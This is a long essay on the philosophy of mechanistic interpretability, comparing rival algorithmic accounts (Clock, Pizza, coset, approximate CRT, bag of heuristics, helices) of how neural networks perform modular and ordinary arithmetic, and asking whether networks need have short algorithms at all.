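Pluralists hold that several descriptions can be equally good. In the philosophy of science, Angela Potochnik has argued that the world is too complex for a single complete explanation, as have Stephen Kellert and colleagues. People who want different things from an explanation, or who simplify in different ways, can give different explanations without contradicting one another. We can say that the switch network checks for a count of exactly one, or that it checks for at least one and for no more than one, which is closer to what q and p do. Both descriptions are true, and which is better depends on whether we plan to change p.

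This kind of pluralism does not extend to the two original algorithms, because they contradict each other about three switches. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* makes a similar point about its rival explanations. The paper held the goal and the method of simplifying constant, so differences in goal or method cannot explain the conflict. A bolder pluralist could reply that some conflicting rivals are equally good, but would have to show that no further evidence could separate them, not just that current tests had failed to.

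Pragmatists say that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* offers this view as an alternative to requiring a unique explanation, citing the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. Geiger and colleagues require only control for implementation, which is a similar view, but they don't apply it to explanation. The best argument for pragmatism is that prediction and control can be tested. If two algorithms gave the same predictions for every input and every intervention, it would make no difference to anyone using the network which one it really runs.

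But pragmatists must usually choose an explanation before they know how well it will predict. Both switch algorithms fit the training patterns perfectly, so someone who had seen only those patterns would need some other reason to trust one of them when a third switch came on. Simplicity and independent evidence are meant to provide that reason, but they are useful only if they tend to favor the algorithm that correctly predicts what the network will do. A pragmatist who relies on them has therefore accepted much of the realist's view.

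If two algorithms differ on some input or intervention, a realist, a pluralist and a pragmatist should all want to run the same test. They disagree about cases that no test could settle, such as whether B₁ in the hand-built network records "same" or "different". A pluralist can accept both labels, and a pragmatist can use the more convenient one. A realist has to say either that one label is correct, although nothing in the network is evidence for it over the other, or that the two versions are the same algorithm in different notation. The second answer is more plausible, but it means giving up Marr's view that the choice of notation is part of the algorithm.

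## Modular addition: one task, several proposed algorithms

Much of the evidence about competing algorithms comes from one small task. A network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by n, written (a + b) mod n. This is addition on a clock face with n hours. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary labels that don't show, for example, that 7 comes between 6 and 8. It gives each of the n possible answers a score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest score. Researchers can check every input because there are only n², but they have still proposed several algorithms and disagree about which of these are rivals.

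### Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with n = 113 on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them to start answering the others correctly. The researchers concluded that it had learned a procedure that later papers call Clock:

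1. Place each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, which the network stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/n, and the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 wind round the circle.
2. Add the two angles, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Compare the total with the angle of each possible answer c.

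The resulting logit is

Clock(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answer always scores almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, for instance, the right answer scores 1 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five have equal weight, the right answer gets a total of 5 and the answer that is 8 too high gets 1.4.

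Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also found directions in the MLP's activations that closely followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for each frequency.

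This is good evidence that the network computes and uses those quantities. It is weaker evidence about how the network performs the second step, which requires multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues attributed that step to the attention and MLP layers together, and the later dispute is mostly about what happens in those layers.

### Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, which can in effect multiply information from the two inputs, while the other had constant attention, which can only add it. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but the constant-attention transformers did not fit the Clock algorithm.

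Zhong and colleagues proposed that it takes the average of the two points. This average lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, so the network can find the answer from the line, much as one could tell which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. The logit is

Pizza(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

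The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The second factor is Clock's logit.

With n = 12 and a frequency of 1, each number is 30° from the next:

| | 3 + 5 | 3 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two points | 90° and 150° | 90° and 270° |
| Their average | 0.87 from the centre, at 120° | The centre |
| Right answer | 8 | 0 |
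| Clock's logit for the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza's logit for the right answer | 0.87 | 0 |
| Pizza's highest logit for a wrong answer | 0.75 | 0 |

The points for 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their average is zero, and Pizza gives all 12 answers a logit of 0. Clock adds 90° and 270° to get 360°, which is the angle of the right answer, 0. Pizza can't single out the right answer by using other frequencies either, because the two points are still opposite at odd frequencies, and even frequencies give 0 and 6 the same logit.

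The networks avoided this problem because 59 is odd, so no two points are exactly opposite. Two numbers 29 apart have a first factor of only 0.03 at frequency 1, but 0.999 at frequency 2. A network that uses several frequencies can therefore get every pair right.

Pizza also needs simpler operations than Clock. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as in the hand-built same-or-different network. Zhong and colleagues show that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, so a network can double the angle of the average without multiplying. The approximation is loose (at t = 22.5° it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71), and the real networks used a more complicated version.

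The two procedures also respond differently to intervention. Suppose we run a network on 1 + 7, where the answer is 8, and replace the result of its second step with the result from 3 + 9. At frequency 1, Clock's total changes from 240° to 0°, so its highest-scoring answer changes from 8 to 0. Pizza's average at this frequency is zero for both pairs, so the swap does not change it.

### Measurements that separated them

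Zhong and colleagues used two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the stored coordinates of a and of b. The responses should be identical for Pizza, which uses only the sum of the coordinates, but they usually differ for Clock, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the right answer's logit among pairs the same distance apart, divided by its variation over all pairs. It should be low for Pizza, whose logit depends on that distance.

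| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, the constant-attention network was right on only 32.8 per cent of pairs, and it failed at particular distances, as the Pizza algorithm would. This pattern is better evidence for Pizza than the overall fit is, because Clock would not make the same mistakes.

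The researchers also compared the logits from single circles of this network with both formulas. Pizza's explained about 99 per cent of the variance and Clock's about 75 per cent. Clock's figure is high because the formulas overlap so much that Clock's should explain 8/π², or 81 per cent, of the variance even in perfect Pizza logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) confirmed the 81 per cent figure with artificial logits and concluded that explained variance alone cannot distinguish the two.

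Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks fell between the two, which suggested that they used Clock for some frequencies and Pizza for others. Networks also often ran several imperfect copies of Pizza at once, one for each circle, so that one copy could compensate for another's errors.

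These two procedures did not cover every network. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of their deeper ones, met their strict standard for circular embeddings. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites their paper, among others, when it describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

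### Whether trained networks run Clock at all

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of transformer run the same algorithm. They looked at the totals that reach the units of the first MLP layer, before ReLU. Most units of frequency k receive approximately

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are constants, called phases, that training sets for each unit. If the two phases are equal in every unit, the totals depend only on the sum of the two points. They then form a flat disc, as in Pizza. If the phases are independent, the totals preserve both points separately and form a torus, the surface of a ring. Clock's circle does not appear in either case.

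They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and found a disc in both, with two dimensions accounting for over 99 per cent of the variation. The phases were nearly equal in hundreds of other networks, with either kind of attention. A network that received the two numbers side by side and had no attention produced a torus instead. They concluded that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

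Their measurements partly contradict this conclusion. They describe the two kinds of transformer as very close under all metrics, but in their table they label the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong". They also report that some units in the transformers with ordinary attention already carry a term that depends on a + b, so attention does some of the multiplying, though weakly.

A result from 2026 helps to explain how both sides could have good evidence. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers a layer of ReLU units that receive the totals above, where each unit adds to the logit for c in proportion to cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). The paper proves that if the phases are random and independent, the network's answer is almost certain to be right once there are enough units. No unit multiplies a by b, but we can work out the average contribution of a unit and compare it with the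 two formulas:

Independent phases: 0.135 · cos(w(a + b − c))

Equal phases: 0.212 · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first is the Clock formula and the second is the Pizza formula, apart from the constants. The same kind of unit can therefore produce either formula, depending on how closely its two phases match. Partly matched phases produce something in between.

This also means that a network can produce Clock's logits without adding angles in its attention layer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks to add modulo 31 under several learning rules, and distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in all of them. Adding Pizza's terms to the fit explained at most another 0.12 per cent of the variance, compared with 19 per cent for artificial Pizza logits. So trained networks do run Clock if "Clock" means the output formula. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' claim is more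 plausible if "Clock" means a network that has added the angles before its MLP.

Even a correct formula for the units may not be the only one that works. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs three idealised networks, one with cosine waves for its input and output weights, one with square waves for both, and one with square waves for the input weights and cosine waves for the output weights. All three almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer grows. The difference in wave shape seems more like a difference in implementation than in algorithm.

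### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers had a similar disagreement about networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and must output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Like the numbers modulo n, the permutations form a group, a set whose members can be combined and undone.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. In this algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c, and adds up the diagonal entries to get the logit for c. For rearrangements of five objects, with the simplest matrices,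 this total is the number of objects that end up where they started. It is 5 if c is right, because undoing c then returns every object to its place, and at most 3 if c is wrong. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Clock is a special case.

In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Networks trained from different starting weights used different representations and learned them in different orders. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks follow the same principles, and against strong universality, in which they develop the same features and circuits.

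In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks in the same way and found the same representations, but concluded that the networks work with cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 3 form a coset. A unit in a coset circuit receives two inputs that cancel if the answer lies in a particular coset. If they do not cancel, the unit makes answers outside that coset more likely. Together, many such units narrow the possibilities to one answer. Stander and colleagues warned that observational data can be consistent with more than one theory, as soon happened with their own theory.

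Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both accounts had missed. In its simplest form, the network gives each of the five places a different number and has a unit for each of the 25 combinations of object and final place. For object 1 and place 3, the unit's total is the number of the place where the first rearrangement puts object 1, minus the number of the place whose contents the second rearrangement moves to place 3. If the two places are the same, object 1 ends up in place 3 and the total is zero. If the total is positive, the unit lowers the score of every answer that puts object 1 in place 3.

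The right answer gets no such penalty. The five totals for a wrong answer are not all zero, but they add up to zero because each place number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. At least one total is therefore positive, so every wrong answer gets a penalty.

This explains why both earlier accounts had supporting evidence. The input weights of these units fit a single representation and are also constant on cosets, and Wu and colleagues prove that any weights with both properties have the structure they found. But the earlier accounts disagree about the steps. Chughtai and colleagues said that the ReLU units multiply matrices, without showing how, whereas these units compare places and penalise mismatches.

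Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to measure how much accuracy their account and the coset account could guarantee across 100 networks. The coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. Wu and colleagues' account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 networks, and the proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to check every input. For roughly half the networks the guarantee was about zero, and many of these networks departed from the proposed structure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

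They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction. The interventions' success therefore did little to support the coset account, although their failure could have counted against it.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) try to bring all these accounts under one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one problem about remainders with several smaller ones. To find (45 + 56) mod 91, we can work modulo 7 and modulo 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. Modulo 7, the numbers are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Modulo 13, they are 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder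 of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

Each remainder picks out a coset, such as 3, 10, 17 and so on for remainder 3 modulo 7, and the answer is the number that all the cosets share. Some units can pick out cosets exactly. With n = 66 and a frequency of 11, a unit responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. But the Chinese remainder theorem can't split the task into smaller moduli when n is prime, and networks also learn the task for primes such as 59 and 113.

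McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. With n = 59 and a frequency of 17, a unit that responds most strongly to 0 has a cosine of 1 there, 0.994 at 7 and 0.977 at 14, but −0.24 at 1. Numbers a few steps of 7 apart have similar cosines for this unit, and a run of such numbers is an approximate coset. In the proposed algorithm, the network uses several frequencies, units at each frequency pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network adds up their outputs.

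The number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are random, m of them are enough when

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Here "enough" means that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong answer by more than δm. For ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, a network needs 6 frequencies for n = 59 and 9 for n = 5,900. The Chinese Remainder Theorem also splits the task into at most about log n smaller problems, since n has at most log₂ n prime factors.

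McCracken and colleagues covered more networks than the earlier studies did, training MLPs and transformers with one to four layers for both prime and composite n. The number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. In the MLPs, they could replace every unit's total with fitted sine waves and keep perfect accuracy. In the transformers, this worked for the first layer, but later layers also needed terms in a + b. When n was 66, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

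MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding were an exception. They used all the available frequencies, about n/2, and the researchers do not know why. Adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduced the number.

The logarithm is weaker evidence for the Chinese Remainder Theorem than it may seem. The proof uses only a sum of cosines at random frequencies, the sum Nanda and colleagues had already described for Clock. The number of checks would also grow like log n in many schemes where each check rules out a fixed share of the remaining wrong answers. The definition of an approximate coset is also very permissive, because it allows a run long enough to include all n numbers. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer units are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any sine wave satisfies this. The evidence that units follow sine waves is therefore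 more informative than the theorem about cosets. The preference for exact cosets when n is 66 is the best sign that the comparison with remainders adds something.

McCracken and colleagues call the shared solution, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, an "abstract algorithm", but in an appendix they also place it at Marr's computational level. It seems to belong at the algorithmic level, though as a coarse description. At the computational level, the network adds modulo n, as would a network that added normally and then subtracted n when necessary. The shared solution excludes that method because it specifies periodic representations and a way to combine them.

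### Two algorithms or two implementations

McCracken and colleagues note that earlier researchers used "algorithm" for what happens at a single frequency, whereas they use it for the strategy of the whole network. This distinction removes much of the conflict. Clock and Pizza are two ways to compute each frequency's contribution to the output. The abstract algorithm only requires the network to add up these contributions, so at the level of the whole network, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm.

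Described in more detail, they are two algorithms, and the difference affects what we can predict. Someone who knew only the abstract algorithm could not predict that a network reduced to one circle would fail on nearly opposite pairs, or what would happen if we swapped the result of the second step between 1 + 7 and 3 + 9. The boundary between the two algorithms is not sharp, because a unit's phases can match to any degree. But Blass's example of the stacks of exam papers showed that two methods can be worth distinguishing even when a gradual series connects them.

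Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give a different reason to treat them as one algorithm. The disc is a linear projection of the torus, so they suggest that all the networks use the same family of shapes to compute the same map, from a pair of points to a single point on a circle. But that map is modular addition itself, expressed geometrically, and computing it through different intermediate steps is close to what people usually mean by using different algorithms. The projection also loses information because it sends all opposite pairs to the centre, and this is the weakness that distinguishes Pizza from Clock.

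### What universality supports

The best argument for describing networks by their algorithms is that an algorithm may carry over from one network to another even when the weights do not. Modular addition looks like a good example. Networks trained on it differ in their weights and in the frequencies they use, but most of those studied represent numbers as points on circles and combine several frequencies.

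This argument can succeed too easily, however, because Sun and Toneva showed that any two networks that compute the same function share a description if the grain is coarse enough. One could always respond to a disagreement like the one between Clock and Pizza by describing the networks more abstractly. Universality supports the algorithmic level only if some accurate network could have failed to fit the shared description. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem meets this condition, since it would not fit a network that had memorised all n² answers or one that added normally and subtracted n. The MLPs that used about n/2 frequencies did not match its prediction of log n, and nobody has shown whether Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks fit it. The shared description is therefore informative, but it supports something close to Chughtai and colleagues' weak universality, because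 researchers would still have to examine each network to find its frequencies and how it computes them.

Two descriptions can also look more different than they are. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta et al., 2024) reported that networks trained to multiply modulo n use all frequencies equally, unlike networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this result came from measuring frequencies with the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5, the same as 12 mod 7. The paper ordered the numbers by their exponents and found that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 used only a few frequencies, as in addition.

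The similarity between the algorithms is probably not just a product of clever relabelling, because the relabelling is a fixed rule from number theory and makes the network's own weights much simpler, which an arbitrary relabelling would be unlikely to do. The rule works because multiplication modulo a prime, excluding zero, has the same structure as addition, so the networks may resemble one another largely because their tasks do. Groups also have a great deal of symmetry, which favours periodic solutions. There is no comparable guarantee that two networks trained to predict text will learn the same algorithm.

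## Whether a network need have an algorithm at all

Interpretability researchers usually assume that a trained network has an algorithm to find. *Unboxing the Black Box* defines the field as studying a network's computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". That assumption worked well for networks that add modulo n, but modular addition has a short solution. A network trained on text has to handle spelling, grammar, facts and much else, and it might have no algorithmic description much shorter than its weights.

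### Marr's Type 2 theories

Marr himself raised this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977). Some problems, such as the cash register's, have what he called a Type 1 theory, which states what to compute and why before addressing how. Others may need many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". He called an account of this kind a Type 2 theory.

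Marr's example was protein folding. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape. At each moment only a few of the possible interactions along the chain are decisive, and those few keep changing. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, so it fails if most of them are crucial at some stage. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now accurately predicts the final shape of many proteins using a large trained network, but nobody has turned that network into a short theory of folding.

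Marr also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. A similar limit holds in mathematics, where no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program that produces given data. Researchers can show that a network has a short description by producing one, but they can rarely prove that it has none.

Marr's distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 theories concerns problems, whereas interpretability researchers study particular solutions to them. Addition has a clear Type 1 theory, but a network could still add through many interacting processes. Marr suspected something similar of people, remarking in *Vision* that when we do mental arithmetic we are doing something well, but it is not arithmetic.

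### Rules that hold approximately

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, proposed a less drastic view in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He held that the exact laws governing a network concern its activations and weights, and that algorithms that work on symbols describe the network only approximately, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

One of his examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the current if a resistance goes up. Given a consistent question and enough time, it answered as if it were applying Ohm's law. Given an inconsistent question or too little time, it settled on an answer that satisfied as many of the constraints as possible, whereas a program applying the rules one by one might have produced no answer. Ohm's law therefore predicts the network's answers under good conditions,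 but it does not describe the steps that produce them.

An algorithm can help explain a network that follows it only approximately. Ku and colleagues argue that knowing the ideal solution to a problem is useful even then, because the system's departures from it show what still needs explaining. For example, GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. A procedure that only replaced letters would do equally well on both. The gap suggests that GPT-4's answer also depends on how likely the text is, and we could add this to the account. But other departures may require more additions, and if Marr's worry is justified, the account may never be both short and accurate.

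### Explaining the training instead

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network and train it to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They suggested explaining a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule, and expected the same approach to work better for brains than describing what each neuron does.

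The 100 lines are short partly because they leave out the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the code and the data together are far longer than the network. We also cannot use the code to predict what the network will do with a new input unless we repeat the training and run the result. And the code leaves out differences between networks trained with the same code, such as those that learned to combine permutations using different representations.

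Lillicrap and Kording are right that much of what a network learns cannot be described briefly, because the world cannot be either. No rule generates the capitals of all countries, so a network that knows them has to store them. But a network that stores many facts can still have a short algorithm, just as someone who looks up a name in a long telephone directory follows a short procedure. A network would lack a short algorithm only if the procedure were itself long, or if we could not separate it from the stored facts.

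### What supports Explanatory Optimism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a much more hopeful Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most or all of a network's important behaviour if they have memory aids and as much time as they need. The conjecture is limited to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", which the paper leaves for later work to define, so it is unclear which networks are included. The paper does not argue for the conjecture, but it contains material that one could try to use in support of it.

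The paper compares understanding with computation. A general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps some intelligences can likewise understand any other of the same class. But simulating a system is different from understanding it. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out Llama's forward pass without learning anything about how the model works. Each token would take about 250 years, at one multiplication a second and roughly one multiplication per parameter.

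A better argument is that a network that answers new questions correctly must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities make compression possible. However, this shows only that the network compresses the data, which does not imply that a person can compress the network. Engineers can often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 with little loss of accuracy, but such a description still grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the paper's goal is an explanation that grows more slowly.

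Researchers have found algorithms in networks for symmetry, for the same-or-different task and for modular addition. All three tasks have short solutions, so these findings are only weak evidence that networks have algorithms for tasks that may not have short solutions.

The conjecture could also hold for a network's concepts but not for its procedure. A network with no alien concepts might still combine thousands of simple rules in a way nobody could follow. Some researchers think language models do arithmetic this way.

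### Three accounts of arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four open language models: two sizes of Llama 3, a Pythia model and GPT-J. Each prompt joined two numbers with one of the four basic operations, as in "226 − 68 =". The researchers kept each number small enough to be a single token.

They focused on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and looked for its circuit by activation patching. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they held all other components at their average activations, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. About 200 units (1.5 per cent) in each of the later MLPs were enough for most of this performance.

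The researchers then plotted the activation of each important unit against the two numbers. One unit in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a feature of one number, such as whether it is even. After looking at many plots, the researchers defined several types of rule, or heuristic, and wrote a program to match units with them. The program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation. For 226 − 68, several heuristics each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make 158 the highest-scoring answer.

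To test this account, the researchers switched off all the units for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the heuristic applied, and usually fell less on other prompts. Switching off the units for several heuristics that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off equally many units for heuristics that did not apply. In the Pythia model, removing 25 units per layer for applicable heuristics brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They concluded that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics".

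*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion about some of the same models. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. According to them, each model places a number along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they call this arrangement a generalised helix.

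The models then add angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. Take 36 + 59:

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Number at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| Repeats every 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The larger circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the smaller one. The smaller circle therefore gives a much more reliable last digit. Only the line can distinguish 42 from 142.

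Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by intervening on GPT-J. They ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the model's state at that number with its state for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Using the nearest fitted point on the helix instead, which takes nine numbers to specify, raised the score by 7.21, while using the nine directions in which the states varied most raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the shape is not so flexible that it can fit any data. However, the helix did worse than the nine directions when the task was to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 or solve a simple equation.

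Kantamneni and Tegmark also divided GPT-J's addition into stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. They acknowledge that a model might use Clock alongside other methods, as some small networks seem to combine Clock with Pizza.

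Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced its MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and traced how features influenced one another when the model added 36 and 59. One path combined the rough sizes of the numbers and indicated a total near 92. A parallel path combined the last digits, 6 and 9, and indicated a total ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying a 1. The researchers say that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

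### How far the accounts conflict

Many heuristics are what we would expect from units that read a helix. Suppose a unit's input follows the cosine of an angle on the 100-number circle, peaking at a sum of 65, and the unit is active when the cosine is above 0.58. It will then be active for sums from 50 to 80 and from 150 to 180. A unit that reads the 10-number circle, with a peak at 5 and a threshold of 0.9, will be active only when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would describe these units as heuristics for a range and a last digit, and the two paths in Claude provide the same two kinds of information.

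The accounts still differ on how the model's computation is organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the model represents the sum before it produces an answer. As evidence for this step, they found that nine numbers describing the helix for the sum could replace GPT-J's state at the last position. At some layers these worked better than the 27 directions in which that state varied most. The evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1.

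Later research suggests that the bag of heuristics is at least partly organized. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Tanja Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of MLP units for the ones, tens and hundreds, and could change a chosen digit of the answer by intervening on its group. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models writing an answer from left to right use a heuristic of looking only one digit ahead to decide whether there will be a carry. This is not enough to find the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, because the tens add up to 9 and whether they produce a carry depends on the ones. Such cases are fairly uncommon in sums of two numbers but more common in sums of several, where the models did badly, as the heuristic predicts.

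### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast heuristics with algorithms, but a collection of heuristics can itself be an algorithm. We can write theirs as a procedure that checks which heuristics apply, adds up their support for each answer, and outputs the answer with the most support. The forward pass is also a procedure, so to be more than a relabelling of it, this description should be much shorter than the weights or let us predict something without running the network.

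The two paths in Claude could meet this standard. A procedure that takes a rough estimate of the total and picks the nearest number with the right last digit needs only a table of 100 pairs of digits and an estimate that is never off by more than 4. It also makes distinctive mistakes. If the estimate for 31 + 52 is 6 to 14 too low, the answer will be 73, exactly 10 too low. Someone who forgets a carry also ends up 10 too low, but only in sums that have a carry, and 31 + 52 has none. The procedure needs no separate variable for the carry. That would fit the result in Llama, where the parasite features did not show that the model uses one, although Llama and Claude may add differently.

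It is harder to say whether the 3,200 units that Nikankin and colleagues studied meet the standard. Each heuristic is easy to state, but a list of heuristics leaves out how strongly each unit responds and how much support it gives to each answer. When the model was wrong, more heuristics applied on average than when it was right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support, so counting the heuristics that apply would not predict the model's errors. Switching units off also shows only that they are necessary, not that the heuristics alone would produce the right answers.

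In a more demanding test, Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote a formula for the input to each of GPT-J's 4,587 most important units, using the helices for the two numbers and their sum. When these formulas replaced the real inputs, the units kept about 75 per cent of their performance. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, while each unit has 4,096 incoming weights, so the formulas are about 150 times shorter than the weights they replace. But together they still contain about 124,000 numbers. A table of the answers to all 10,000 sums would be shorter, though it would not show how GPT-J finds them.

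GPT-J's addition thus seems to have a short, coarse description, in terms of helices and angles, that is only approximately true. More detailed descriptions soon become long, as Marr expected of a Type 2 theory. Both teams note that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

### What a partial fit means

A formula that preserves 75 per cent of performance fits only partly, and so does an algorithm with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) well below 1. Such a score may mean that the algorithm is exactly right for some inputs or slightly wrong for all of them. In the first case, the share of inputs for which the algorithm holds can be higher than the score. Suppose a network follows the algorithm on only 80 per cent of inputs, and an interchange succeeds only if both the base and the source are among them. With randomly chosen pairs, the IIA is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

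In this example, the algorithm accurately describes most of what the network does, and researchers need only find out where it stops applying. An algorithm that is slightly wrong everywhere may be only a loose approximation.

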